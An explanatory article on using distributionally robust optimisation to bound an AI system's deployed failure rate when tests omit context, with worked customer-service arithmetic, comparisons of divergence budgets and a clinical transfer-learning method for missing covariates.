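# Worst-case bounds on deployed AI performance when tests omit the deployment context

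## Test scores, deployed performance and the context that tests leave out

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model performs a chosen set of tasks. The evaluator grades the model's outputs, often using a second model, and reports the share that are correct. People then use this score to decide whether a company should put an assistant in front of its customers, or to judge whether a model could help someone break into a computer network. Performance in real use can differ from the score because many tests leave out context such as account histories, memory of earlier conversations, connected tools and the user's own behaviour.

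Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a family of methods from statistics and operations research, is one way to bound deployed performance when the conditions of use differ from those of the test. The analyst sets a limit on how far the conditions of use may depart from some reference, usually the test conditions, and computes the worst average result that any conditions within the limit could produce. This bound is guaranteed only if the actual conditions of use fall within the limit and the analyst's other assumptions hold.

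*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines external validity as "whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions". This guide for outside evaluators, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), advises them to imitate real use as far as is practical. For example, a test of a customer-facing application should have prompts, exchanges and tasks like those of actual customers. The guide does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it still have to work out what a score implies for conditions that were impractical to imitate.

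### What an error bar covers

Careful evaluators report a confidence interval with the score, but it is easy to read too much into that interval. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes two quantities that can be confused when only one accuracy figure is reported. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and its interval is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. Both intervals cover only questions like the benchmark's own, asked under the benchmark's conditions.

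Suppose an assistant fails 100 of 1,000 test cases. The usual 95% interval for its failure rate runs from about 8.1% to 11.9%. With 100,000 cases and the same failure rate, the interval narrows to between 9.8% and 10.2%. If the assistant fails 17.5% of the time in real use, the extra 99,000 cases make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to that rate.

Statisticians call the missing component distributional uncertainty. Because of sampling bias or some other unknown shift, the data may come from a different distribution than the one the analyst wants to describe (*Calibrated inference*, 2022). In *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) construct an interval that allows for both such a shift and sampling error. Part of the interval's width does not shrink as observations are added, and the analyst must set that part by stating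 beforehand how strong the shift may be.

### Tasks, context and outcomes

Let X be the observed covariates, which are what the evaluator knows about a task both in testing and in deployment, such as the text of the request. Let U be the context, which is everything else that affects the outcome in deployment, including memory, tools, documents and the user's situation. Let Y be the outcome, with Y = 1 for a failure and Y = 0 for a success, so the average of Y is the failure rate.

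The test distribution P describes how often each combination of task, context and outcome occurs in the evaluation, and the deployment distribution Q describes how often each occurs in real use. The evaluation estimates E_P[Y], the average failure rate under P, but the decision depends on E_Q[Y], the average failure rate under Q.

The division of the inputs into X and U follows Li, Hong and colleagues (2026). In *Distributionally Robust Transfer Learning with Structurally Missing Covariates*, they studied a medical prediction model that relied on measurements that the places adopting it did not record. In AI evaluation, the missing inputs can be the user's personal circumstances. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe for Whom?* that the same answers to health and finance questions scored 5 out of 7 for safety when the grader knew nothing about the user, and 3 when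 the grader knew that the user was highly vulnerable.

An invented example will serve for the calculations. A company tests a customer-service assistant. Some cases depend on the customer's earlier history with the company, such as a refund that a colleague promised last month, and the assistant fails 55% of these. It fails 5% of all other cases. History matters in 10% of the tests, so the test failure rate is

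0.10 × 55% + 0.90 × 5% = 10%.

If history matters in 25% of deployment cases, the deployed failure rate is

0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 5% = 17.5%.

The assistant is as good as before, and the requests may look the same too, since "Where is my refund?" can come from a first-time buyer or from someone in the middle of a long dispute. If a share q of cases depends on history, the failure rate is 5% plus q times 50 percentage points, so each 10-percentage-point increase in q raises the failure rate by 5 percentage points.

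### Three parts of the gap

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) diagnoses a drop in performance in a common way, by splitting the average change into a covariate shift, which is a change in how often each X occurs, and an outcome shift, which is a change in Y given X. An analyst who sees only X cannot split the change further, so the outcome shift combines two different effects. The same request may arrive in a different mix of contexts, or the same request in the same context may have a different outcome.

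Bringing U into the notation pulls these apart. Write r_P(x,u) for the failure rate in testing on task x in context u, and r_Q(x,u) for the corresponding rate in deployment. The test failure rate is the sum, over all tasks and contexts, of P(x) · P(u|x) · r_P(x,u). Replacing the three factors one at a time with their deployment counterparts gives E_Q[Y] − E_P[Y] as the total of three sums:

- the change in tasks, Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · P(u|x) · r_P(x,u)
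- the change in context given the task, Σ Q(x) · [Q(u|x) − P(u|x)] · r_P(x,u)
- the change in outcomes given both, Σ Q(x) · Q(u|x) · [r_Q(x,u) − r_P(x,u)]

To illustrate all three changes, suppose the tests contain equal numbers of billing and delivery requests. History matters in 16% of the billing tests and 4% of the delivery tests, which averages to the original 10%. In deployment, three quarters of the requests concern billing, and history matters in 30% of billing cases and 10% of delivery cases, for an average of 25%. The new mix of requests alone would raise the failure rate from 10% to 11.5%, and the new mix of contexts within each kind of request raises it further to 17.5%. Now suppose the assistant also fails 63% of the history-dependent cases in deployment, against 55% in the tests, because real histories are longer than the ones the testers wrote. This change in outcomes adds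 two percentage points, bringing the deployed failure rate to 19.5%.

The split depends on the order of replacement. Replacing the contexts before the tasks reduces the context part from 6 points to 5 and increases the task part from 1.5 to 2.5, with the same total. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) acknowledges a similar arbitrariness in its own decomposition. The size of the outcome part also depends on how finely the analyst describes U. If U recorded the length of each history instead of a yes or no, some or all of those last two points would move into the context part.

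The split is useful because an evaluator can handle each part differently. X is known in both testing and deployment, so the evaluator can correct for the change in tasks by reweighting the test results to match the deployed mix of requests. For the change in outcomes, Li and colleagues assume that the same task in the same context has the same distribution of outcomes in testing and deployment, which they call Conditional Stability. They concede that nobody can check this at a site where the context is missing. If it holds, the only remaining unknown is how often each context occurs for a given task. In the simple form of the example, with one kind of request and fixed failure rates of 55% and 5%, a change in the mix of contexts accounts for the whole rise in the overall failure rate from 10% to 17.5%.

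### What the tests record and what deployment logs

How much the test data can contribute depends on how the tests treated the context.

In the easiest situation, the tests vary the context and record it. Each of the company's test cases then has a label for whether history mattered, so the evaluator can compute the 55% and the 5% separately.

The problem is harder when the tests vary the context without recording it. History still matters in 10% of the cases, but nobody knows which ones, and the evaluator sees only the overall failure rate of 10%. An assistant that fails 10% of the time whatever the history would produce the same result. At a deployment share of 25%, the first assistant would fail 17.5% of the time and the second 10%. Testing more cases in the same way would never tell them apart. When rival explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot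 settle the matter, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out about hidden attributes in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, also warn that evaluators who have not specified the context may credit or blame the model for effects of workflow, incentives or the way people use it.

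Public benchmarks can omit even basic conditions. The leaderboards for TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of software work, specify no limit on tokens. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and a limit on them roughly limits how much computing the model can use on a task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) had to estimate typical token use from token totals, and found 1 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and roughly 0.5 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro.

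In the third situation, the deployment context never occurs in the tests. If every test customer has a blank account, the test failure rate is 5%, and the data contain no information about the 55%. This violates the overlap condition, which requires every deployment context to have some chance of appearing in testing. Without overlap, the sum for the change in context requires failure rates that no test has measured. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that this kind of mismatch leaves the usual measure of a change in outcomes ill-defined.

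Deployment context counts as unlogged if the evaluator has no record of it, either because no one kept one or because someone else holds it. The second case is fairly common. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe that the developer or operator of a deployed system often has the fullest records of its use and failures, and also has a stake in the result of the evaluation. Even good records cover only the events someone chose to log.

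Under Conditional Stability, the two distinctions combine as follows for the customer-service assistant.

| Context in the tests | Deployment context logged | Deployment context unlogged |
|---|---|---|
| Varied and recorded | The evaluator can calculate the 17.5% | The failure rate is 5% plus half of an unknown share |
| Varied but unrecorded | The 25% share is available, the separate failure rates are not | Only the average of 10% is available |
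| Never occurs | The 25% share is available, the failure rate in those cases is not | Only the 5% for blank accounts is available |

Only with records on both sides can the evaluator do without a worst case.

### The worst case and its direction

DRO replaces the unknown deployment distribution with a set of candidates, called the ambiguity set, and reports the worst average among them. For the assistant with recorded tests and unlogged deployment, the worst failure rate is 17.5% if the company is willing to say that history matters in at most 25% of deployment cases, and 25% if it will only say at most 40%. With no limit, the worst rate is 55%, which the company already knew. A cap on one share is a crude way to restrict the ambiguity set. The deviation budgets in the DRO literature usually restrict it by limiting the distance between whole distributions.

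The "optimisation" in the name refers to a further step in many applications, where the analyst searches for the predictor with the least bad worst case. An evaluator testing a finished system only needs to calculate that system's worst case.

Critics fairly object that worst-case analysis can be too cautious. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann note that any statistical finding breaks down under arbitrary shifts, and that worst-case analyses can report instability after very small ones. They discuss an alternative that treats shifts as random and assesses average robustness. That seems a poor fit for an assistant tested only on customers with blank accounts when most real customers' accounts are not blank, because the difference is systematic. A better way to avoid excessive caution is to limit the ambiguity set to what is unknown. Li and colleagues argue for this over sets that let every variable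 shift at once, and they restrict their own set to the distribution of the missing variables given the observed ones.

The worst case can be lower or higher performance than the tests found, depending on the question. It is lower performance for a company that wants to rely on a useful capability, and higher performance for a government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose the 55% and 5% are success rates at a harmful task with and without an expert using the model. If experts make at most a quarter of the attempts, the overall success rate is at most 17.5%.

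There is good reason to think that deployed performance can exceed test scores. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways of getting more out of a trained model, including access to a command line or the internet, better prompts, and software that guides the model through repeated attempts. It cites research in which the gains were comparable to multiplying training compute by between five and twenty. A later study by the institute concluded that fixed computing budgets in tests lead decision-makers to underestimate AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success on software tasks rose by about 25% as the budget went from one to ten million tokens, and that about 8% of the cybersecurity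 tasks were solved only with budgets above ten million. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the models levelled off within the standard budget. How much a missing condition matters can therefore depend heavily on the kind of task.

For dangerous capabilities, a test result is a lower bound on what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that protective measures must therefore go beyond what a model has demonstrated, though how far beyond is uncertain. An upper bound from distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is an attempt to quantify that margin under stated assumptions.

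Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must test with methods that match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected context of use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends mean accuracy for measuring typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. However, a worst case over test items still describes performance under test conditions, and gives little information about performance with an expert user whom the tests never included.

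The two directions also call for different choices of Q. A company deciding whether to adopt an assistant can reasonably average over all its customers. For a cyberattack, Q should describe the attempts of capable attackers, with the tools and patience they would bring. These attackers are so few that they would barely affect an average over everyone who uses the model, including the millions who ask about recipes and spreadsheets.

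## How a deviation budget becomes a worst-case bound

The calculation is simplest when the tests varied the context and recorded it, so that only the deployment context is unlogged. The evaluator then has a measured failure rate r(x,u) for each task x in each context u, and knows P(u|x), how often each context accompanied each task in the tests. The missing piece is Q(u|x), the same frequency in deployment. The worst case is the largest value of

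Σ Q(x) · q(u|x) · r(x,u), summed over all tasks and contexts,

that any choice of q(u|x) can produce while staying within a deviation budget ρ of P(u|x).

This calculation holds the assistant fixed and varies only the mix of contexts. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) calls such a maximisation "nature's subproblem", as if nature picked the least favourable distribution after the analyst had committed to a decision.

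In the customer-service example with one kind of request, the only unknown is q, the share of cases that depend on history. The worst case is the largest q the budget allows, so the example is easy to check by hand.

### What has to be true for the bound to hold

The maximum is a bound on the deployed failure rate under four conditions:

- The same task in the same context fails as often in deployment as in the tests (conditional stability).
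- Every context that accompanies a task in deployment also accompanied it in some of the tests (overlap).
- The actual deployment distribution lies inside the ambiguity set.
- The evaluator knows the task frequencies Q(x), or puts a separate bound on them.

If the actual distribution is one of the candidates, its failure rate cannot exceed the highest rate among them.

If conditional stability fails, the bound can be wrong even when the budget is correct. With the longer real histories described earlier, the deployed failure rate at a share of exactly 25% is 19.5%, which exceeds the bound of 17.5%.

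In *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kepplinger and Vidyashankar (2026) point out that overlap is only a minimum requirement. Even with overlap, a context may be so rare in the tests that its density ratio (how many times more common it is in deployment than in the tests) is very hard to estimate.

Of the conditions, an evaluator with unlogged context can do least about membership in the set. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar call it "a modeling condition" because unlabelled data from deployment cannot confirm it. Suppose the company budgets for a share of 25% and the true share is 30%. The assistant then fails 20% of the time, and the test results and the text of the deployed requests may give no sign of a problem.

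Task frequencies are usually the easiest condition to meet, because the evaluator can often read or sample the requests. Kido (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, describes a comparable case in which a state government relies on a trial of an employment programme in another state. The government knows its residents' ages and past earnings but not how they would respond to the programme, so Kido holds the actual mix of residents fixed and lets only their responses vary.

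### Six units for the same shift

A deviation budget has to be stated in some unit. The density ratio of context u is w(u) = q(u)/P(u). When the share of cases that depend on history rises from 10% to 25%, w is 2.5 for those cases and about 0.83 for the others. The table gives the size of this shift in six common units.

| Budget | What it limits | Shift from 10% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap | The largest value of w | 2.5 |
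| Chi-squared | The average of (w − 1)² under the test distribution | 0.25 |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | The average of log w under the candidate deployment distribution | 0.092 nats |
| Total variation | The largest change in the probability of any event | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein | The least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other | 0.15 |
| Squared energy distance | Twice the average distance between a test context and a deployment context, minus the average distance between two test contexts and between two deployment contexts | 0.045 |

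The chi-squared figure is 0.10 × 1.5² + 0.90 × (1/6)² = 0.25. The KL figure is 0.25 × log 2.5 + 0.75 × log 0.83, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural.

The Wasserstein and energy distances also need a distance between contexts. Coding context as 0 or 1 puts "history matters" and "history does not matter" one unit apart. If the company instead recorded the number of relevant earlier messages, and this was always 0 or 20, the same shift would measure 3 in Wasserstein distance and 0.9 in squared energy distance. A budget in either distance can be interpreted only if the analyst states how contexts are coded. The density-ratio cap, chi-squared, KL and total variation depend only on how often each context occurs.

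Definitions of these divergences also differ, and using the wrong one changes the bound. Some authors halve the chi-squared divergence, so their 0.25 is 0.5 in the unit used here. Chi-squared and KL are asymmetric, so swapping the test and deployment distributions changes chi-squared from 0.25 to 0.12 and KL from 0.092 to 0.072. A budget taken from another study should therefore be used with that study's formula.

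### Pricing the deviation

With two contexts, the evaluator can solve for q directly. A real test suite might distinguish hundreds of contexts, and finding the worst case then means choosing hundreds of probabilities that together stay within the budget and sum to 1. A second version of the problem, called its dual, has only one or two unknowns.

The dual replaces the limit on deviation with a penalty. The analyst gives every candidate, including those beyond the budget ρ, a score equal to its failure rate minus λ times its deviation, plus λρ, where λ ≥ 0. A candidate within the budget has a penalty of at most λρ, so its score is at least its failure rate. The highest score over all candidates is therefore an upper bound on the worst case for any such λ, and the analyst searches for the λ that makes this bound lowest.

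This is easier because the contexts no longer share a budget once the multiplier on the deviation budget is fixed. A second multiplier, λ₀, enforces the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. This leaves a small separate problem for each context, usually with a known solution.

Chi-squared and KL are both averages, under the test distribution, of a convex function φ of the density ratio. For chi-squared φ(w) = (w − 1)², and for KL φ(w) = w log w − w + 1. For budgets of this kind Kuhn and colleagues derive

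worst case = the minimum, over λ₀ and λ ≥ 0, of λ₀ + λρ + E_P[λ · φ*((r − λ₀)/λ)],

where φ*(t) is the largest value of t·s − φ(s) over all s. Apart from the two numbers and the budget, the right-hand side contains only an average over test data.

The two sides are equal when the budget is above zero and φ is continuous at 1, as both functions are. *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport* (Chen and Roth, 2026) studies problems where unbounded losses or infinitely many constraints can break this equality. An evaluation with a finite list of contexts and failure rates between 0 and 1 avoids those difficulties.

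#### Chi-squared

For chi-squared, φ*(t) = t + t²/4 as long as t is at least −2. Putting this into the dual gives

E_P[r] + λρ + E_P[(r − λ₀)²]/(4λ).

The best λ₀ is the average failure rate, which turns the last term into the variance divided by 4λ. The best λ is then the standard deviation divided by 2√ρ, and the bound becomes

E_P[r] + √(ρ · Var_P(r)).

The variance is that of the failure rate across contexts. In the example it is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50² = 0.0225, so the standard deviation is 15 percentage points. The square root of a 0.25 budget is 0.5, so the bound is 10% + 0.5 × 15 points = 17.5%, as expected.

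If the assistant failed equally often in every context, the variance would be zero and no change in the mix of contexts could raise its failure rate. The margin grows with the square root of the budget, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the margin. An evaluator who mistakes a halved budget of 0.25 for an unhalved one reports a bound of 17.5%, when the intended budget gives 20.6%.

The formula can be loose because it allows negative probabilities. Replacing its plus sign with a minus gives a best case of 2.5% for the assistant, although the failure rate cannot fall below the 5% of cases without history. The result is still a valid bound, but the full dual, where φ*(t) is −1 for every t below −2, can give a tighter one.

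#### Kullback-Leibler

For KL, λ₀ also drops out, and the bound is

the minimum over λ of λρ + λ · log E_P[exp(r/λ)].

There is no general formula for the λ that gives the tightest bound, but it can be found by searching over one number. With the example's budget of 0.092 nats, λ = 1 gives a bound of 20.5%, λ = 0.3 gives 18.5%, and the minimum is 17.5%, at λ ≈ 0.455. Every λ gives a valid bound, so stopping the search early only makes the bound somewhat looser.

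The worst-case distribution multiplies each context's test frequency by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1, so weight shifts smoothly toward contexts with more failures. At the best λ, this triples the odds that a case depends on history from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25% of cases.

*Statistical Limit Theorems in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) shows that only the curvature of φ at w = 1 matters as the budget shrinks towards zero, so a very small KL budget of ρ acts like a chi-squared budget of 2ρ. A budget of 0.092 nats is already too large for this approximation. It gives 16.4%, which is below the true worst case and therefore not a bound.

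#### The remaining budgets

A density-ratio cap limits how much more common any case can be in deployment than in the tests. With a cap of 2.5, the worst deployment distribution consists of the worst 40% of the tests, since 1/2.5 = 0.4. In the example, these are the 10% that depend on history and another 30% that do not, and the assistant fails 17.5% of them.

Under a total variation budget, the worst case replaces a fixed fraction of the cases, taken from those with the lowest failure rate, with cases from the context with the highest. If the average failure rate is 10%, replacing 15% of cases that fail 5% of the time with cases that fail 55% of the time raises the average by 7.5 points, to 17.5%.

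The Wasserstein dual again uses a price λ, this time for each unit of distance:

the minimum over λ of λρ + E_P[the largest value, over contexts v, of r(v) − λ · distance(u,v)].

Each test case in context u can move to any other context v, but the move incurs a penalty. At λ = 0.5, moving a case without history to one with history gains 50 points and incurs a 50-point penalty, so the net gain is zero. The expression equals 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.10 = 17.5%.

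Energy distance generally has no comparably short formula. Li and colleagues enforce the budget numerically, raising or lowering a penalty on the distance while they train a model that generates contexts. When contexts are coded 0 and 1, however, the distance is twice the squared change in the share, and a budget of 0.045 again limits the share to 25%.

### Where the budgets disagree

All six budgets give 17.5% only because one number describes any change between two contexts. A third context is enough to separate them.

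Suppose the history-dependent tests fall into two groups. In 1% of all tests, the account is under a fraud review and the assistant always fails. In another 9%, the account has ordinary history and the assistant fails half the time. The average failure rate over both groups is still 55%, and the overall failure rate is still 10%. The next table keeps the budgets that matched before and takes the worst case over the contexts that occur in the tests.

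| Budget | Fraud reviews in the worst case | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio cap of 2.5 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Chi-squared, 0.25 | 3.9% | 17.9% |
| KL, 0.092 nats | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Total variation, 0.15 | 16% | 24.3% |

The cap limits every context in proportion to its frequency in the tests, so a context that makes up 1% of the tests can never exceed 2.5% of deployment. Total variation treats an added percentage point of fraud reviews the same as an added percentage point of anything else, and the worst case uses the whole budget on fraud reviews. A company that expects a general drift towards harder customers would want something like the cap or chi-squared. If it fears that one rare kind of case might suddenly become common, as after a data breach, total variation is more suitable. The evaluator should choose a budget before seeing the bound each one gives, to avoid the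 temptation to pick the one with the most welcome answer.

Budgets also differ in whether they allow contexts that never occurred in the tests. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), an earlier review, uses the word "popping" for a case whose probability is zero in the reference distribution and positive in the worst case. Chi-squared and KL budgets rule this out because any new context makes the divergence infinite. Total variation, Wasserstein and energy distance allow it unless the analyst forbids it. The bound then depends on failure rates that nobody has measured. In the original two-context example, a total variation budget of 0.15 gives a bound of 17.5% if the worst case may include only tested contexts. If it may also include an untested one, and the evaluator has no better upper limit on that context's failure rate than 100%, the bound is 24.3%.

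The divergence can easily be infinite. If each customer's full message history counts as its own context, hardly any history in deployment will exactly match one from the tests. Every chi-squared or KL budget around the raw test cases, however large, then excludes the actual deployment distribution. Grouping histories into a few categories restores overlap, but it makes the bound depend more on conditional stability, because the histories within a category may be longer or messier in deployment. Wasserstein distance avoids the grouping by counting similar histories as close together. It requires a defensible measure of similarity and some knowledge of how failures vary with it.

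### One budget per task or one for all

With several kinds of task, the evaluator must also decide what the budget applies to. Suppose half the test requests ask about opening hours, and the assistant always answers them correctly. The other half ask for refunds, and the assistant fails these exactly when a colleague made the customer a promise earlier, which is true of 20% of the refund tests. Deployment has the same even split between the two kinds of task. With a chi-squared budget of 0.25, there are three possible results.

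| What the budget applies to | Refund requests in the worst case | Of these, with an earlier promise | Worst failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| The average over tasks | 50% | 48% | 24% |
| Tasks and contexts jointly | 58% | 43% | 25% |

When each task has its own budget, the budget for opening hours has no effect, because no context makes those requests fail. When the budget applies to the average, the worst case can have no deviation on opening hours and a deviation of 0.5 on refunds. The joint budget also allows the share of refund requests to rise to 58%, although the evaluator knows it is 50%.

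The variances explain the ordering. Across all cases, the variance of failure is 0.09, of which 0.08 comes from differences between contexts within a task and 0.01 from differences between tasks. The averaged budget uses only the within-task variance, which gives a bound of 10% + √(0.25 × 0.08), or about 24%. The joint budget uses the total variance, which gives 10% + √(0.25 × 0.09) = 25%.

Li and colleagues reject joint sets because they are too cautious, but the excess in this example is less than one percentage point. It is much larger when failure rates vary widely by task but not by context. If refund requests failed 20% of the time whatever the customer's history, no change in context could push the overall failure rate above 10%, and both of the other budgets would give a bound of exactly 10%. The joint budget would give 15%, because it allows a mix of requests that the evaluator can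 see is wrong.

The lower bound from separate budgets depends on the stronger assumption that no single task has shifted by more than 0.25. If earlier promises turn up in 48% of real refund requests while opening hours stay as they were, the average shift is still within budget, but the true failure rate is 24%, four points above that lower bound. Separate budgets suit an evaluator who can defend a limit for each task, while someone who has only a general sense of how different deployment is should use the average.

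The bound also depends on which task mix the distance is averaged over. Li and colleagues use the task mix of the source data, which in an evaluation means the tests. Suppose refunds are 10% of the tests but half of deployment. Averaged over the test mix, a large shift among refund requests uses little of the budget, because refunds get only a tenth of the weight. A chi-squared budget of 0.25 then allows earlier promises in 83% of refund requests, and the worst deployed failure rate is 42%. Averaged over the deployment mix, the same budget still gives 24%. Kepplinger and Vidyashankar include a reference distribution that combines the deployment mix of observed covariates with the conditional distribution from the source, so a deviation from it counts in proportion to how often the task occurs in deployment.

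### Sampling error and real shift

Much of the DRO literature instead uses a budget to protect against the chance that a finite sample from the distribution of interest is unrepresentative. The sample is the reference, and the set only has to be large enough to contain the distribution that produced it, so the budget can shrink as the sample grows. Kuhn and colleagues describe divergence sets whose budget is a constant divided by the number of observations N. These sets yield confidence intervals with the correct coverage as N increases.

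The ordinary error bar is a bound of this type. For N tests, a chi-squared budget of 3.84/N applied to individual outcomes gives the usual 95% interval. At a 10% failure rate, those outcomes have a variance of 0.09. The earlier upper ends of 11.9% for 1,000 tests and 10.2% for 100,000 correspond to budgets of 0.00384 and 0.0000384.

The budget of 0.25 for the shift in context is 65 times the first of these and about 6,500 times the second. Sampling error alone would require a budget that large only if the company had run about 15 tests. Running more tests doesn't justify lowering the 0.25 budget, because it doesn't change how many customers have a history with the company.

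The two uses are easy to confuse because they share formulas and often software. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* that most existing guarantees require the budget to vanish as the sample grows, so DRO then guards against overfitting but not against sizeable shifts. An evaluator who runs 100,000 tests and accepts a default budget proportional to 1/N will report a "robust" failure rate of 10.2% that offers no protection against a change in context. Kido instead explicitly uses a positive budget around the source population that stays the same regardless of sample size.

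A complete bound needs an allowance for each kind of error. Suppose 100 of the company's 1,000 tests depend on history. Because the 55% estimate comes from only those 100 tests, its margin of error is almost 10 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for the 5% estimate. If the company caps the deployed share at 25%, the worst-case estimate is 17.5%, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 20.2%. With 100,000 tests in the same proportions, the upper end drops to 17.8%. More testing can bring it as close to 17.5% as the company likes, but to get below that, the company would need a reason to believe a lower cap holds.

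The company could also reduce the uncertainty without running more tests, by making more of them depend on history. History-dependent cases make up a tenth of the tests, but in the worst case they receive a quarter of the weight and contribute most of the uncertainty. If half of the 1,000 tests depended on history, and the evaluator reweighted the results to the 25% cap, the upper end would fall from 20.2% to about 19.3%.

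## A worked method: predicting cardiac arrest outcomes with missing covariates

Emergency medicine has a close parallel to an evaluation with context recorded in tests but no logs from deployment. A US research registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital includes how fast the ambulance arrived, how much epinephrine (adrenaline) the patient received and how acidic their blood was. The data from Singapore, Japan and Korea lack these measurements. A model that needs them to predict recovery can't run on that data, while anyone using a model without them implicitly assumes that ambulance care in those countries is like American care.

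Li and colleagues developed a method for this problem called DRUM, short for "Distributionally Robust Unsupervised transfer learning with structurally Missing covariates". "Unsupervised" means the model trains without outcomes from the new place. A covariate is "structurally missing" if it is missing for a whole population, rather than just for a few patients.

The observed covariates X are the patient's age, sex and initial heart rhythm, and whether anyone witnessed the arrest or gave CPR. The three ambulance measurements are the context U. The outcome Y is 1 if the patient leaves hospital with good brain function and 0 otherwise, so here a higher average is better.

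The source data include X, U and Y for 9,755 US patients. For the 5,933 patients in Singapore, training uses only X. The outside tests use data from 64,262 patients in Japan and 8,484 in Korea. In the US data, the missing measurements are hard to predict from X, yet they account for about 40% of the total feature importance, a measure of how much a model relies on each input.

### From the objective to a forecast

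Let m(x) be the forecast probability of a good outcome for a patient with observed covariates x. DRUM scores a forecast by

E[Y² − (Y − m(X))²],

which is the reduction in squared error compared with always forecasting zero. It looks for the forecast with the highest score under the least favourable distribution of U given X. The ambiguity set contains every such distribution whose squared energy distance from the US one, averaged over the US patients, is at most the deviation budget ρ. The mix of observed covariates stays fixed at Singapore's.

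This looks like a search over two unknown functions at once, but it reduces to a search over one. Write f(x,u) for the probability of a good outcome given both sets of covariates. Conditional stability makes f the same in both countries. The argument then has four steps:

1. For a patient with given x and u, the expected score is 2·f(x,u)·m(x) − m(x)².
2. Averaging over a candidate distribution q(u|x) replaces f(x,u) with its average, f_q(x). The result is linear in q and concave in m, and the ambiguity set is convex, so a standard minimax theorem allows the analyst to choose q first and m second.
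3. For any fixed q, the best forecast is m(x) = f_q(x), and its score is f_q(x)².
4. The least favourable q is therefore the one that minimises the average of f_q(x)² over the target patients.

The robust forecast is the probability of a good outcome under that q. Probabilities cannot be negative, so making their squares small pulls the forecasts toward zero.

Suppose DRUM has to forecast whether the customer-service assistant will fail, with Y = 1 for a failure and only one kind of request. History matters in 10% of the source cases, and a squared energy distance of 0.045 allows that share to be anywhere from 0 to 25%. The failure rate can then be anywhere from 5% to 17.5%. DRUM forecasts 5%, although the worst-case bound from the same ambiguity set is 17.5%.

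The forecast is low because it is scored against a forecast of zero. A rule that minimised the worst squared error without this comparison would forecast 17.5% here, because yes-or-no outcomes are harder to predict the closer their probability is to 50%. The probability of a good outcome after cardiac arrest is usually well below 50%, so that rule would tend to raise the forecasts, while DRUM lowers them.

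The direction also depends on the arbitrary choice of which outcome to code as Y = 1. If Y = 1 meant a poor outcome, DRUM would pull the probability of a poor outcome toward zero, making its forecasts more optimistic.

### Training a generator of missing covariates

The ambulance measurements are continuous, so the analyst cannot list every possible context and assign each a probability. Li and colleagues instead train a neural network, called the generator, which takes a patient's observed covariates and random noise and produces a set of ambulance measurements. Running the generator many times for the same patient, with fresh noise each time, gives a sample from a distribution of U given X. Changing the network's parameters changes that distribution.

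A neural network first learns f(x,u) from the US patients. The generator then learns to imitate the US ambulance measurements, and afterwards moves away from them in the least favourable direction. The forecast for a new patient is the average of f over many generated sets of measurements, so it needs only X.

In the imitation step, the generator minimises an energy score. The score is the average distance between real and generated measurements, minus half the average distance between two generated sets for the same patient. Without the subtraction, the generator could get a low score by producing one typical value every time.

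The rise in this score above its best value measures how far a generator has moved from the US distribution. If the imitation was accurate, the rise equals half the squared energy distance defined earlier. The clinical application's budget of 0.3 limits the rise, so it corresponds to a squared energy distance of 0.6.

Units also matter here, because the middle half of the US patients span 0.27 in blood pH but 2.75 minutes in response time. Unless the analyst rescales the variables, the generator can make a very large change to blood pH while using little of the budget.

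To find the least favourable distribution, the generator minimises

the average over target patients of [the average of f(x, generated u)]² + λ · (rise in energy score − ρ).

The algorithm alternates between two updates. One adjusts the generator to lower this expression. The other raises the multiplier λ if the generator is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, if the generator is under budget. This is called primal-dual training because it updates both the distribution and the multiplier.

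The search can underestimate how bad the worst case is, which would matter if its result were used as a bound. It explores only the distributions in the ambiguity set that the network can produce, and training may stop early or get stuck before finding the worst of them. An unfinished search with the chi-squared or KL dual overestimates the worst case instead, so the bound still holds.

### Correcting errors in the outcome model

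Everything so far relies on an estimate of f, and the search for a worst case tends to find errors in that estimate. If the network badly underestimates recovery for some unusual combination of measurements, the generator's objective rewards producing that combination.

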